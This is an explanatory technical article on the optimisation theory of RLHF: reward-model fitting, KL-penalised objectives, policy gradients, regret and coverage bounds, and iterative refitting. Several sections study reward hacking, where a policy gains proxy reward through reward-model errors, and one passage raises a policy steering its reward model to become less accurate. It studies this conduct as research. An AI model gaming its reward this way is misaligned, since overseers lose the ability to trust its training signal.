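# Optimisation theory of reinforcement learning from human feedback

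## How reinforcement learning from human feedback is set up as an optimisation problem

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers fit a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score, to people's comparisons of answers. They then adjust the language model in many small steps so that its answers score higher. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. It is now one part of a longer process called post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides this process into imitation of example answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result.

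Optimisation theory treats adjusting the language model as a mathematical problem, with a quantity to maximise, a starting point and a rule for updating the model to increase that quantity. Researchers use it to study how fast training raises the reward people care about, where it stalls and where it ends up. Developers mostly judge a reward model by how often it ranks answers the way people do, which leaves open whether a reward model that ranks answers correctly is also a good one to train against.

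### From demonstrations to a reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT. The team began with GPT-3, a model trained only to predict the next piece of text. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers on about 13,000 prompts. This stage, called supervised finetuning, minimises the average of $-\log \pi(y\mid x)$, where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model produces the demonstrated answer $y$ to the prompt $x$.

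People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset in which the prompt asks who the South African president is. One model named Jacob Zuma, while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source. The annotator preferred the Ramaphosa answer. This adds one preference pair to the dataset, consisting of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.

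To turn pairs into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Each answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a person prefers one answer depends only on its lead over the other:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula by assuming that a judge perceives each answer's reward plus an independent random error, drawn from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, and picks the answer with the larger total. The model has to allow for some noise because the InstructGPT contractors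 agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.

Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the observed preferences are as probable as possible. Equivalently, training minimises the negative log-likelihood

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

If the reward model scores the preferred answer 3 points above the other, the loss for that pair is about 0.05. If the margin is only 1 point, the loss is 0.31, and if the preferred answer scores 1 point below the other, the loss is 1.31. Liu and colleagues point out that when the score is a linear function of fixed features, minimising this loss is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features. In practice the reward model is a language model with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number.

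The loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score for a prompt does not change it. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the contractors' demonstrations had an average score of zero. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores is the log odds that a person prefers one answer to the other, so a test that checks only the order of answers loses information.

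### The objective

Reinforcement learning starts from the finetuned model. In its vocabulary a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. Here the situation is a prompt, the action is a whole output, and the policy is the language model. Each prompt receives one output and one score, after which the episode is over, a set-up known as a bandit problem. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the objective that training tries to maximise in the standard form:

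$$\phi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{S}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_{\mathrm{P}}(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for all the trainable parameters of the policy $\pi_\theta$, and $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of training prompts. The inner expectation is the average proxy reward $r_{\mathrm{P}}$, usually the learned reward model's score, over outputs sampled from the policy. The initial policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model as it stood when this stage began. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it:

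$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as the policy favours outputs that the initial policy rarely produced. The coefficient $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

Developers include this KL penalty because a learned reward model is unreliable on text unlike its training data. A policy that drifts towards such text can gain proxy reward while its answers get no better or get worse, which is called reward hacking. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the text loses coherence without any penalty. However, Lambert reports that many developers who train models for reasoning on checkable tasks now switch the penalty off, which corresponds to $\lambda = 0$.

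For $\lambda>0$, the maximiser has a closed form, in which each output's initial probability is multiplied by $e^{r_{\mathrm{P}}(x,y)/\lambda}$ and the results are rescaled to sum to one. Nobody can evaluate it for a real model, because the rescaling requires a sum over every possible output. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), which allows roughly $10^{51}$ different outputs of ten tokens. Developers therefore sample some outputs, score them and take a gradient step.

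### Language models as softmax policies

A language model produces its output one token at a time. At each position the network computes a real number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The probability of a whole output is the product over its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{|y|}\mathrm{softmax}\big(f_\theta(x,y_{<l})\big)_{y_l},$$

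where $f_\theta$ is the network and $y_{<l}$ the text written so far. All these logits depend on the same parameters, so a step that makes one output likelier also changes the probability of countless others, including answers to other prompts.

That sharing is what makes exact analysis hard, and theorists often remove it by studying a tabular policy, in which every output to every prompt has its own trainable logit. For one prompt,

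$$\pi_\theta(y) = \frac{e^{\theta_y}}{\sum_z e^{\theta_z}}.$$

Outputs now affect one another only through the denominator, which makes their probabilities sum to one. A tabular policy therefore cannot generalise, so learning that one polite answer scores well does not make a differently worded polite answer more likely. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) shows that even in this simplified problem, expected reward can be a non-concave function of the logits, so the standard guarantees for maximising a concave function do not apply.

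### The policy gradient for one prompt

How a training step changes a tabular policy takes only a few lines to work out. Fix a prompt and leave the KL penalty aside. The expected reward is $V(\theta)=\sum_z \pi_\theta(z)\,r(z)$. Raising the logit of output $y$ makes $y$ likelier and every other output less likely, and differentiating the softmax gives the exact amounts:

$$\frac{\partial \pi_\theta(z)}{\partial\theta_y} = \pi_\theta(z)\big(\mathbb{1}[z=y]-\pi_\theta(y)\big),$$

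where $\mathbb{1}[z=y]$ is 1 if $z$ and $y$ are the same output and 0 otherwise. Multiply by $r(z)$ and sum over all outputs:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial\theta_y} = \pi_\theta(y)\,r(y) - \pi_\theta(y)\sum_z\pi_\theta(z)\,r(z) = \pi_\theta(y)\,\big(r(y)-V(\theta)\big).$$

The term in brackets is the advantage of $y$, its reward minus the policy's expected reward on that prompt. An output's logit therefore rises if the output's reward is above the current average and falls if it is below, at a rate proportional to the output's current probability.

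Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs with rewards 1, 0.5 and 0, and the policy gives them probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The expected reward is 0.4, and the advantages are 0.6, 0.1 and −0.4. Multiplying each advantage by its output's probability gives the derivatives of the expected reward with respect to the logits, which are 0.06, 0.06 and −0.12. The best output has six times the advantage of the mediocre one, but their logits rise at the same rate because the mediocre output is six times as probable. The factor $\pi_\theta(y)$ comes from the softmax, as Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) stress in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. It is present even when every output enters the calculation, so the effect does not depend on rare outputs seldom appearing in a sampled batch.

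Replacing $r(y)$ with $r(y)-\lambda\log\big(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$ in the same formula accounts for the KL penalty. At the start of training the two policies are identical and the logarithm is zero, so the first step depends only on the proxy reward.

Real training has to estimate the gradient from samples. The basic estimator, REINFORCE, averages $(r(y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over sampled outputs, where the baseline $b$ reduces noise without changing the average. The methods in common use differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage:

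- Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network to predict the expected reward, uses it as the baseline, and clips the objective to discourage large changes to the policy in a single update.
- REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples several outputs per prompt and subtracts from each reward the mean reward of the others.
- Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) subtracts the mean reward of the whole group, divides by the group's standard deviation, and keeps PPO's clipping.

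*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) observes that recent pipelines often omit the value network and use estimators such as RLOO and GRPO. PPO's clipping may also matter little. When Ahmadian and colleagues trained Llama and Pythia models, clipping took effect less than 5% of the time on average, and removing it did not noticeably hurt learning. This is some reassurance for theorists, who nearly always analyse the plain gradient.

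They usually make two further idealisations. They assume exact gradients, and they let the step size shrink towards zero, so that training becomes a differential equation known as gradient flow:

$$\frac{d\theta(t)}{dt} = \nabla\phi(\theta(t)), \qquad \theta(0)=\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}.$$

Here $t$ is training time and $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ denotes the parameters of the initial policy. Small steps are realistic because developers use low learning rates in RLHF, and Shang and colleagues note that their results carry over to ordinary gradient ascent with a small enough step. Under gradient flow, the objective never decreases because its rate of change is the squared length of the gradient. Exact gradients are unrealistic, but assuming them helps identify the cause of slow training. If training is slow even with exact gradients, the cause is the objective and the starting point, and drawing more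 samples will not fix it.

### Measuring a reward model

To evaluate the proxy, the theory assumes a ground truth reward $r_{\mathrm{G}}(x,y)$, an unknown score that expresses what people want, and counts training as successful when the expected ground truth reward rises. In experiments a strong reward model stands in for $r_{\mathrm{G}}$, because collecting fresh human judgements throughout a training run is too expensive. Assuming a single ground truth reward is a big simplification, because annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, as Liu and colleagues emphasise, and one score cannot represent all of them at once. The theorems take $r_{\mathrm{G}}$ as given and do not address whose preferences it should reflect.

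Ranking accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the reward model puts the preferred output first. For a prompt $x$ and pairs of outputs drawn from some distribution $\mathcal{D}$, it is the probability that

$$\mathrm{sign}\big(r_{\mathrm{P}}(x,y)-r_{\mathrm{P}}(x,y')\big) = \mathrm{sign}\big(r_{\mathrm{G}}(x,y)-r_{\mathrm{G}}(x,y')\big).$$

Ranking accuracy depends on $\mathcal{D}$. On-policy accuracy uses outputs sampled from the policy being trained, while off-policy accuracy uses outputs from elsewhere, such as a public benchmark with answers by many models. During RLHF the reward model scores only the policy's own outputs, so a high benchmark score may be misleading if those outputs differ from the benchmark's. Ranking accuracy is popular partly because it can be measured with human preference labels, without access to $r_{\mathrm{G}}$.

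Reward variance measures how widely the scores spread over the outputs that the policy tends to produce for a prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_{\mathrm{P}}(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r_{\mathrm{P}}(x,y)-V(\theta)\big)^2\Big].$$

The reward variance is the average squared advantage, which equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two independently sampled outputs. In the example with three outputs, it is 0.09. It differs from the variance of gradient estimates, which concerns sampling noise. The reward variance depends on both the reward model and the policy. A reward model that separates good answers from bad ones sharply in general may still give almost equal scores to the few answers that a particular policy is likely to write.

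Doubling every reward quadruples the variance but leaves accuracy unchanged. For example, if two outputs each have probability one half and rewards of 0.1 and 0.3, the mean reward is 0.2 and the variance is 0.01. Doubling the rewards to 0.2 and 0.6 raises the mean to 0.4 and the variance to 0.04, but the outputs keep the same order, so the reward model is no better at telling them apart. Without a KL penalty, doubling every reward has the same effect on plain gradient ascent as doubling the learning rate. Razin and colleagues therefore normalise reward models to a common scale before comparing their variances, so that a difference reflects how well each model separates the policy's outputs.

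Best-of-N sampling draws $N$ outputs from a fixed policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, with no further training. The choice depends only on the order of the scores, not on the size of the gaps between them, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this purpose. Policy-gradient training multiplies probabilities by advantages, so the size of the gaps affects every step.

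Training against a given reward model raises two questions that need different mathematics: where full optimisation would end, and how fast training moves there. The endpoint is the maximiser of the objective, which depends on the proxy reward, the initial policy and $\lambda$. The speed depends on the size and direction of the gradient along the way. Developers commonly stop after a few passes over the prompts, before reward hacking sets in. If the policy has barely moved by then, the resulting language model can be poor even when the reward model has an excellent maximiser.

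## What reward-model error costs when the policy is fully optimised

The endpoint of training is easier to analyse than its speed, because the maximiser of the KL-penalised objective has a simple closed form. Many theorists therefore assume that training reaches this maximiser exactly, and ask how much worse the resulting policy is when the reward model is imperfect.

### The optimum in closed form

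Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. For a reward $r$, the whole objective fits under one expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{\pi(y)}\right].$$

The numerator is not a probability distribution, because it does not sum to one over all outputs. Dividing it by its total $Z$ turns it into one:

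$$\pi_r(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{Z}, \qquad Z=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}.$$

Substituting $\pi_r$ into the first line gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \lambda\log Z - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_r).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so $\pi_r$ is the unique maximiser. Any other policy $\pi$ falls short of the maximum by exactly $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_r)$. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) models full optimisation as an oracle that returns $\pi_r$ for any reward $r$.

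When one output's reward is $\lambda$ higher than another's, full optimisation multiplies its odds against the other by $e\approx 2.7$. When the gap is $10\lambda$, the factor is about 22,000. Because these odds depend exponentially on the size of the gap, two reward models that rank every output identically can have very different optima.

### Regret and coverage

Let $J(\pi)$ be the KL-penalised objective with the ground truth reward $r_{\mathrm{G}}$, and let $\pi^*$ be its maximiser. Training uses the proxy reward $r_{\mathrm{P}}$ instead and ends at a different policy, $\hat\pi$. The regret is the resulting loss, $J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)$. To see where it comes from, add and subtract $r_{\mathrm{P}}$ inside each expectation:

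$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r_{\mathrm{G}}-r_{\mathrm{P}}] + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r_{\mathrm{P}}-r_{\mathrm{G}}] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\hat\pi).$$

The last term is the gap between the two policies on the proxy objective, which $\hat\pi$ maximises, so the shortfall formula above gives its exact value. Since it can only reduce the regret, dropping it leaves an upper bound:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi) \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r_{\mathrm{G}}-r_{\mathrm{P}}] + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r_{\mathrm{P}}-r_{\mathrm{G}}].$$

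The first term is large if the reward model underrates the best policy's outputs, and the second is large if it overrates the trained policy's outputs. A constant added to every score cancels between the two terms.

Developers fit and test the reward model on outputs from some other distribution $\mu$, often that of the initial policy. A small error under $\mu$ limits the error under $\hat\pi$ only through the ratio of the two:

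$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big|r_{\mathrm{P}}-r_{\mathrm{G}}\big| \le \max_y\frac{\hat\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\;\cdot\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big|r_{\mathrm{P}}-r_{\mathrm{G}}\big|.$$

This is why the central condition in this literature is coverage, meaning that the preference data contain the kinds of output that the best and the trained policies produce. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) distinguishes two versions. Global coverage requires a finite constant that bounds the ratio $\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ for every possible policy $\pi$, where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the initial policy. There are about $10^{51}$ possible ten-token outputs, so at least one has an initial probability of $10^{-51}$ or less. The constant is then at least $10^{51}$, which makes the guarantee useless in practice. Local coverage requires the bound only for policies within a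 fixed KL divergence of the initial policy, where the penalty is meant to keep the trained policy.

The local condition is weaker but still demanding, because a small KL divergence does not rule out a huge probability ratio. Suppose a policy moves 1% of its probability to an output with initial probability one in a billion. The KL divergence is only about 0.15, but that output becomes ten million times as likely.

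### How one rare output can take over

Suppose the initial policy produces a certain output once in 10,000 samples. All outputs are equally good, but the reward model wrongly scores this one $10\lambda$ above all others. Its average error on samples from the initial policy is $10\lambda/10{,}000 = 0.001\lambda$. If each comparison uses two sampled outputs, the faulty score affects about one in 5,000 comparisons, so ranking accuracy is 99.98%.

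At the optimum, the output has weight $0.0001\times e^{10}\approx 2.203$ and all the others together have weight 0.9999, so its probability is $2.203/3.203$, or about 69%. The reward model's average error on the trained policy's outputs is now $6.88\lambda$, nearly 7,000 times its average error on the initial policy's outputs. The regret is $5.71\lambda$, all of it KL penalty incurred for no gain. The regret would be larger if the output were harmful.

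A lead of only $5\lambda$ would have given the output 1.5% of the probability. An output with initial probability $p$ reaches a probability of one half when its lead is about $\lambda\log(1/p)$, which is $9.2\lambda$ for one in 10,000 and $13.8\lambda$ for one in a million. The lead required therefore grows only logarithmically as the output becomes rarer, while the output's contribution to the average error shrinks in direct proportion to $p$. An output with initial probability one in 100 million and a lead of $20\lambda$ ends up with 83% of the probability, although the average error is $0.0000002\lambda$.

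Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove theorems about this mismatch in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. For a given data distribution, a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error level, however small, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model can meet that level and still lead to a policy with high regret. The example shows why both statements hold. When the rarest output's probability is fixed, a small enough average error forces the error on that output to be small too. But if the distribution is chosen after the error level, an output can be so rare that the average stays within that level despite a large error on it. They also show that similar problems persist when training penalises departures from the initial policy.

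*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) identifies a case where a stronger penalty fails as a remedy, even though raising $\lambda$ shrinks every lead relative to it. The result concerns the tail of the reward distribution, or how quickly very high scores become rare among the initial policy's outputs. Let $q_t$ be the probability of a score above $t$ under the initial policy, and suppose a new policy raises the total probability of those outputs to $p=10/t$. Each of them scores at least $t$, so expected proxy reward rises by about 10 or more, and the KL divergence is at most $p\log(p/q_t)$.

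If the tail is heavy, for example $q_t=1/t^2$, this divergence is at most 0.012 for $t=10{,}000$ and at most 0.00016 for $t=1{,}000{,}000$. The policy gains the same reward as the divergence approaches zero, so no fixed $\lambda$ prevents this gain. Only a fraction $10/t$ of the outputs has changed, and if the high scores are errors, ground truth reward stays where it was. With an exponential tail, $q_t=e^{-t}$, the divergence stays near 10 however large $t$ becomes, so the penalty remains effective.

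By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high ground truth reward. They also searched for high-scoring outputs of existing reward models and found results consistent with light tails. Catastrophic failure of this kind therefore seems to be more of a risk for future reward sources than for current ones. The ordinary risk still remains with light tails, because a single finite error was enough in the example above.

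### Guarantees from a fixed set of comparisons

Positive results need assumptions that rule out large hidden errors. The usual assumption is that the reward is linear, $r(x,y)=w\cdot\psi(x,y)$, with $d$ known features $\psi$ and unknown weights $w$. This corresponds to training only the last layer of a reward model. Under this assumption, *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that the maximum-likelihood estimate of $w$ from $n$ comparisons has an error of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, measured along the directions in which the compared answers differ. The weights can remain badly wrong in directions that the comparisons barely cover.

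Their four-answer example shows what this does to a policy. The true weights are −1, 0.1 and 0.9.

| Answer | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

The dataset compares A with B $n-1$ times and B with C once. B is worse than C by 1, but under the Bradley-Terry model it still wins that single comparison with probability 27%. If it does, the fitted weight on the first feature is positive, and a policy that always picks the highest-scoring answer chooses A or B instead of D. When $n$ is large, the reward model in this case usually orders A and B correctly, so it ranks $n-1$ of its $n$ training pairs correctly, yet optimising it produces the second-worst answer. The expected loss is at least 0.1 for every $n$, because more comparisons of A with B give no information about the first feature.

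Zhu and colleagues fix this with pessimism. They score each policy under the least favourable weight vector consistent with the data. A and B now score poorly because their value depends on a single comparison. D still scores well because it differs from C in the same feature as A differs from B, and the data contain $n-1$ comparisons of that difference. The loss falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

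In the regret bound, pessimism removes the second error term because, with high probability, the estimator does not overrate any policy. Only the first term remains, so the data need to cover the best policy's outputs but not those of every policy that training might reach. The exact calculation is infeasible for neural networks, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that penalising distance from the initial policy is a rough substitute.

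Xiong and colleagues extend the analysis to the KL-penalised objective, where the optimal policy samples its answers instead of always choosing the same one. Their simpler method subtracts an uncertainty estimate from each output's score before optimising. The regret is then at most a multiple of the average uncertainty on the best policy's outputs. For a practical uncertainty estimate, they cite Coste and colleagues (2023), who train five reward models and subtract a multiple of the variance of their scores from the mean score.

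The penalty can also speed up learning from good data. By the shortfall formula, the regret on the ground truth objective equals $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi^*)$, which for small errors is roughly the variance of the error under $\pi^*$ divided by $2\lambda$. Because this depends on the squared error, with good coverage the regret shrinks like $1/n$, much faster than the error itself, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* credits Zhao and colleagues (2024) with a regret bound of order $1/n$.

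All these guarantees leave out the training process. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) argues that treating optimisation as exact maximisation reduces the theory to supervised learning of rewards and misses what reinforcement learning itself contributes. It also argues that high-dimensional data rarely satisfy the coverage assumptions. The paper instead analyses how a policy trained on $n$ prompts performs on all prompts, and splits the loss into parts due to chance variation in the prompts, incomplete optimisation, and overfitting to the training set.

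Li and colleagues bound overfitting using algorithmic stability, which measures how much the result would change if one training prompt were different. They assume that as prompts accumulate, the part of any answer's feature vector outside the directions already seen shrinks. An exact optimum on the training prompts then loses at most order $n^{-1/2}$, up to logarithmic factors. $T$ steps of gradient ascent add a term of order $T^{-1/4}$ to the bound, and $T$ steps of stochastic gradient ascent add one of order $T^{-1/8}$. Halving the $T^{-1/8}$ term takes 256 times as many steps, so the bounds establish convergence but don't predict realistic training times.

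This analysis also differs from the regret bound in that it assumes training has access to ground truth rewards, so it does not cover reward-model error. When coverage is incomplete, it further assumes that the feature vectors of all possible answers to a prompt are linearly independent. That allows at most $d$ answers per prompt, a few thousand for typical models, whereas language models can produce vastly more.

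### Refitting the reward model during training

Developers can improve coverage by collecting new comparisons on the current policy's outputs. For Llama 2, Meta began with about 1.5 million open-source comparisons and gathered about 1.4 million more along the way. Xiong and colleagues note that the KL divergence from the initial policy can exceed 25 during PPO training. This divergence is an average log-ratio, so at 25 the policy's outputs are typically tens of billions of times as likely as they were at the start, and a dataset from the initial policy will contain few like them.

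The same authors prove that collecting new comparisons can remove the need for the coverage assumption. In each round, one policy optimises the current reward estimate, while a second explores outputs whose estimated reward relative to the first policy's outputs is most uncertain. For a linear reward, $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons bring the regret below $\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the range of rewards. The difficulty is again that there is no exact measure of uncertainty for neural networks.

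Deliberate exploration may be unnecessary. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO rearranges the closed-form optimum into

$$r(y) = \lambda\log\frac{\pi_r(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \lambda\log Z,$$

and puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry likelihood, where the unknown $Z$ cancels because only differences in reward matter. In the on-policy version, each round samples new pairs from the latest policy. A large enough batch moves the policy closer to the target, its outputs then cover the target better, and the next batch is more informative. By Kim and colleagues' count, reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes a number of comparisons proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, against $1/\varepsilon^2$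 for a learner restricted to samples from the initial policy.

Both counts are multiplied by a coverage coefficient, which in the hardest case considered grows like $e^R$, where $R$ bounds the distance between the initial and target parameters. For $R=10$, $e^R$ is about 22,000. The first batch must be large enough to overcome poor coverage, so on-policy sampling speeds up learning only once the initial policy produces some informative outputs.

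Refitting also changes the optimisation problem, because the policy determines the data, the data determine the reward model, and the reward model determines the next policy. A bilevel problem, which nests one optimisation inside another, captures this dependence. In PARL, a framework by Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), the outer problem is to find a reward that predicts people's preferences over the outputs of the policy that is optimal for that reward. Exact gradients take a lot of computation because each change to the reward changes the solution of the inner problem.

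SAIL, by Ding and colleagues (2024), avoids the nesting with the same rearrangement as DPO. Expressing the reward through its own optimal policy leaves a single objective:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{y_w,y_l\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\sigma\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right)\right].$$

This looks like the DPO objective, but the pairs come from the policy being trained, so changing $\theta$ changes both the data and the fit.

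Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, show that this dependence interferes with the concavity of the objective. They study policies whose logits are linear in features of length at most one. Their proof guarantees that plain SAIL is strongly concave, with a single well-defined peak, only while $\lambda$ times the distance from the initial parameters stays below about 0.174. Useful training has to leave this region, because inside it the implied rewards of two answers differ by at most 0.35, so the model never predicts a preference stronger than 59 to 41.

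Their variant, SAIL-RevKL, subtracts $\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$, whose arguments are in the opposite order from the usual KL penalty. For large enough $\gamma$, this makes the objective strongly concave throughout the bounded set of allowed parameters, so the gradient cannot be small far from the maximum. Wu and colleagues show that about $\varepsilon^{-1}\log(1/\varepsilon)$ samples are then enough to get within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum.

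The proof relies on strong assumptions: linear logits, bounded parameters, unbiased gradient estimates, outputs that vary in every feature direction, and a limit $L$ on how sharply the objective curves. The authors can derive such a limit but find it too large for a meaningful rate, so they assume a smaller one. Their stated error bound multiplies the gap at each step by $(L/\mu)(1-2\eta\mu+\eta^2L^2)$, where $\mu$ is the minimum curvature and $\eta$ the step size. Even with the best step size, this factor is below one only if $L/\mu$ is less than about 1.62, so the curvature must be nearly equal in all directions. The bound also concerns the maximum of the modified objective, whose distance from SAIL's own maximum depends on $\gamma$.

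The experimental results are more encouraging than the conditions of the theorem. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare each model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. On a safety dataset, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters won 43% of comparisons after SAIL-RevKL, 29% after SAIL and 26% after DPO. When they trained only the last layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the setting closest to the theory, the win rate on general instructions rose from 5% with SAIL to 13% with SAIL-RevKL. Results were mixed for a Phi-3 model finetuned with LoRA, a method that trains small matrices added to a frozen network. With SAIL-RevKL it won 30% of comparisons, against 15% with SAIL, but it also lost more often and had a lower average score.

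Convergence of a combined objective does not show that the usual alternation between refitting the reward model and training the policy works. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, examine that alternation with the policy on the outer level. Let $\omega$ be the reward model's parameters and $\omega^*(\theta)$ the values that best fit preferences on the outputs of policy $\pi_\theta$. A policy that took refitting into account would maximise $F(\theta)=\phi(\theta,\omega^*(\theta))$, where $\phi$ is the usual proxy objective. The chain rule splits its gradient in two:

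$$\nabla F(\theta) = \nabla_\theta\phi + \left(\frac{d\omega^*}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_\omega\phi.$$

The first part is the ordinary policy gradient. The second, which Gauthier and colleagues call parameter steering, describes how the policy's outputs will alter the reward model at the next refit. Standard iterative RLHF omits this second part, so the policy may move towards outputs that the current reward model overrates, and refitting on those outputs can reinforce the mistake. They call this alignment collapse.

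Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation, adds an approximation of the missing term to the reward. In the simplest case, with squared error, the correction for an output is

$$-\big(r_{\mathrm{P}}(y)-r_{\mathrm{G}}(y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\omega r_{\mathrm{P}}(y)\big\|^2.$$

The approximate steering term lowers the reward of overrated outputs and raises that of underrated ones, most strongly where the reward model's score is easy to change. This result depends on the approximation. The approximate term measures an output's effect on its own score, which accurate feedback always moves towards the true value. The exact term measures an output's effect on the average future proxy reward of everything the policy writes, and a policy could in principle increase that average by making the reward model less accurate.

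The correction contains the ground truth reward, which developers do not have, so a second version estimates the error from how the reward model's predictions changed between its last two updates. Gauthier and colleagues tested both versions on a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight answers, and they finetuned it on the one with the highest corrected score. Another language model supplied the preferences in place of people, and a third judged answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

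Excluding ties, the version with access to the ground truth stand-in beat standard iterative training in 63% of comparisons. Some of this advantage may come from consulting the stand-in when choosing answers. The version that developers could use in practice won 242 comparisons and lost 201, a 55% win rate excluding its 374 ties. The reported one-sided p-value is 0.029, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057, so the evidence for the practical method is still weak.

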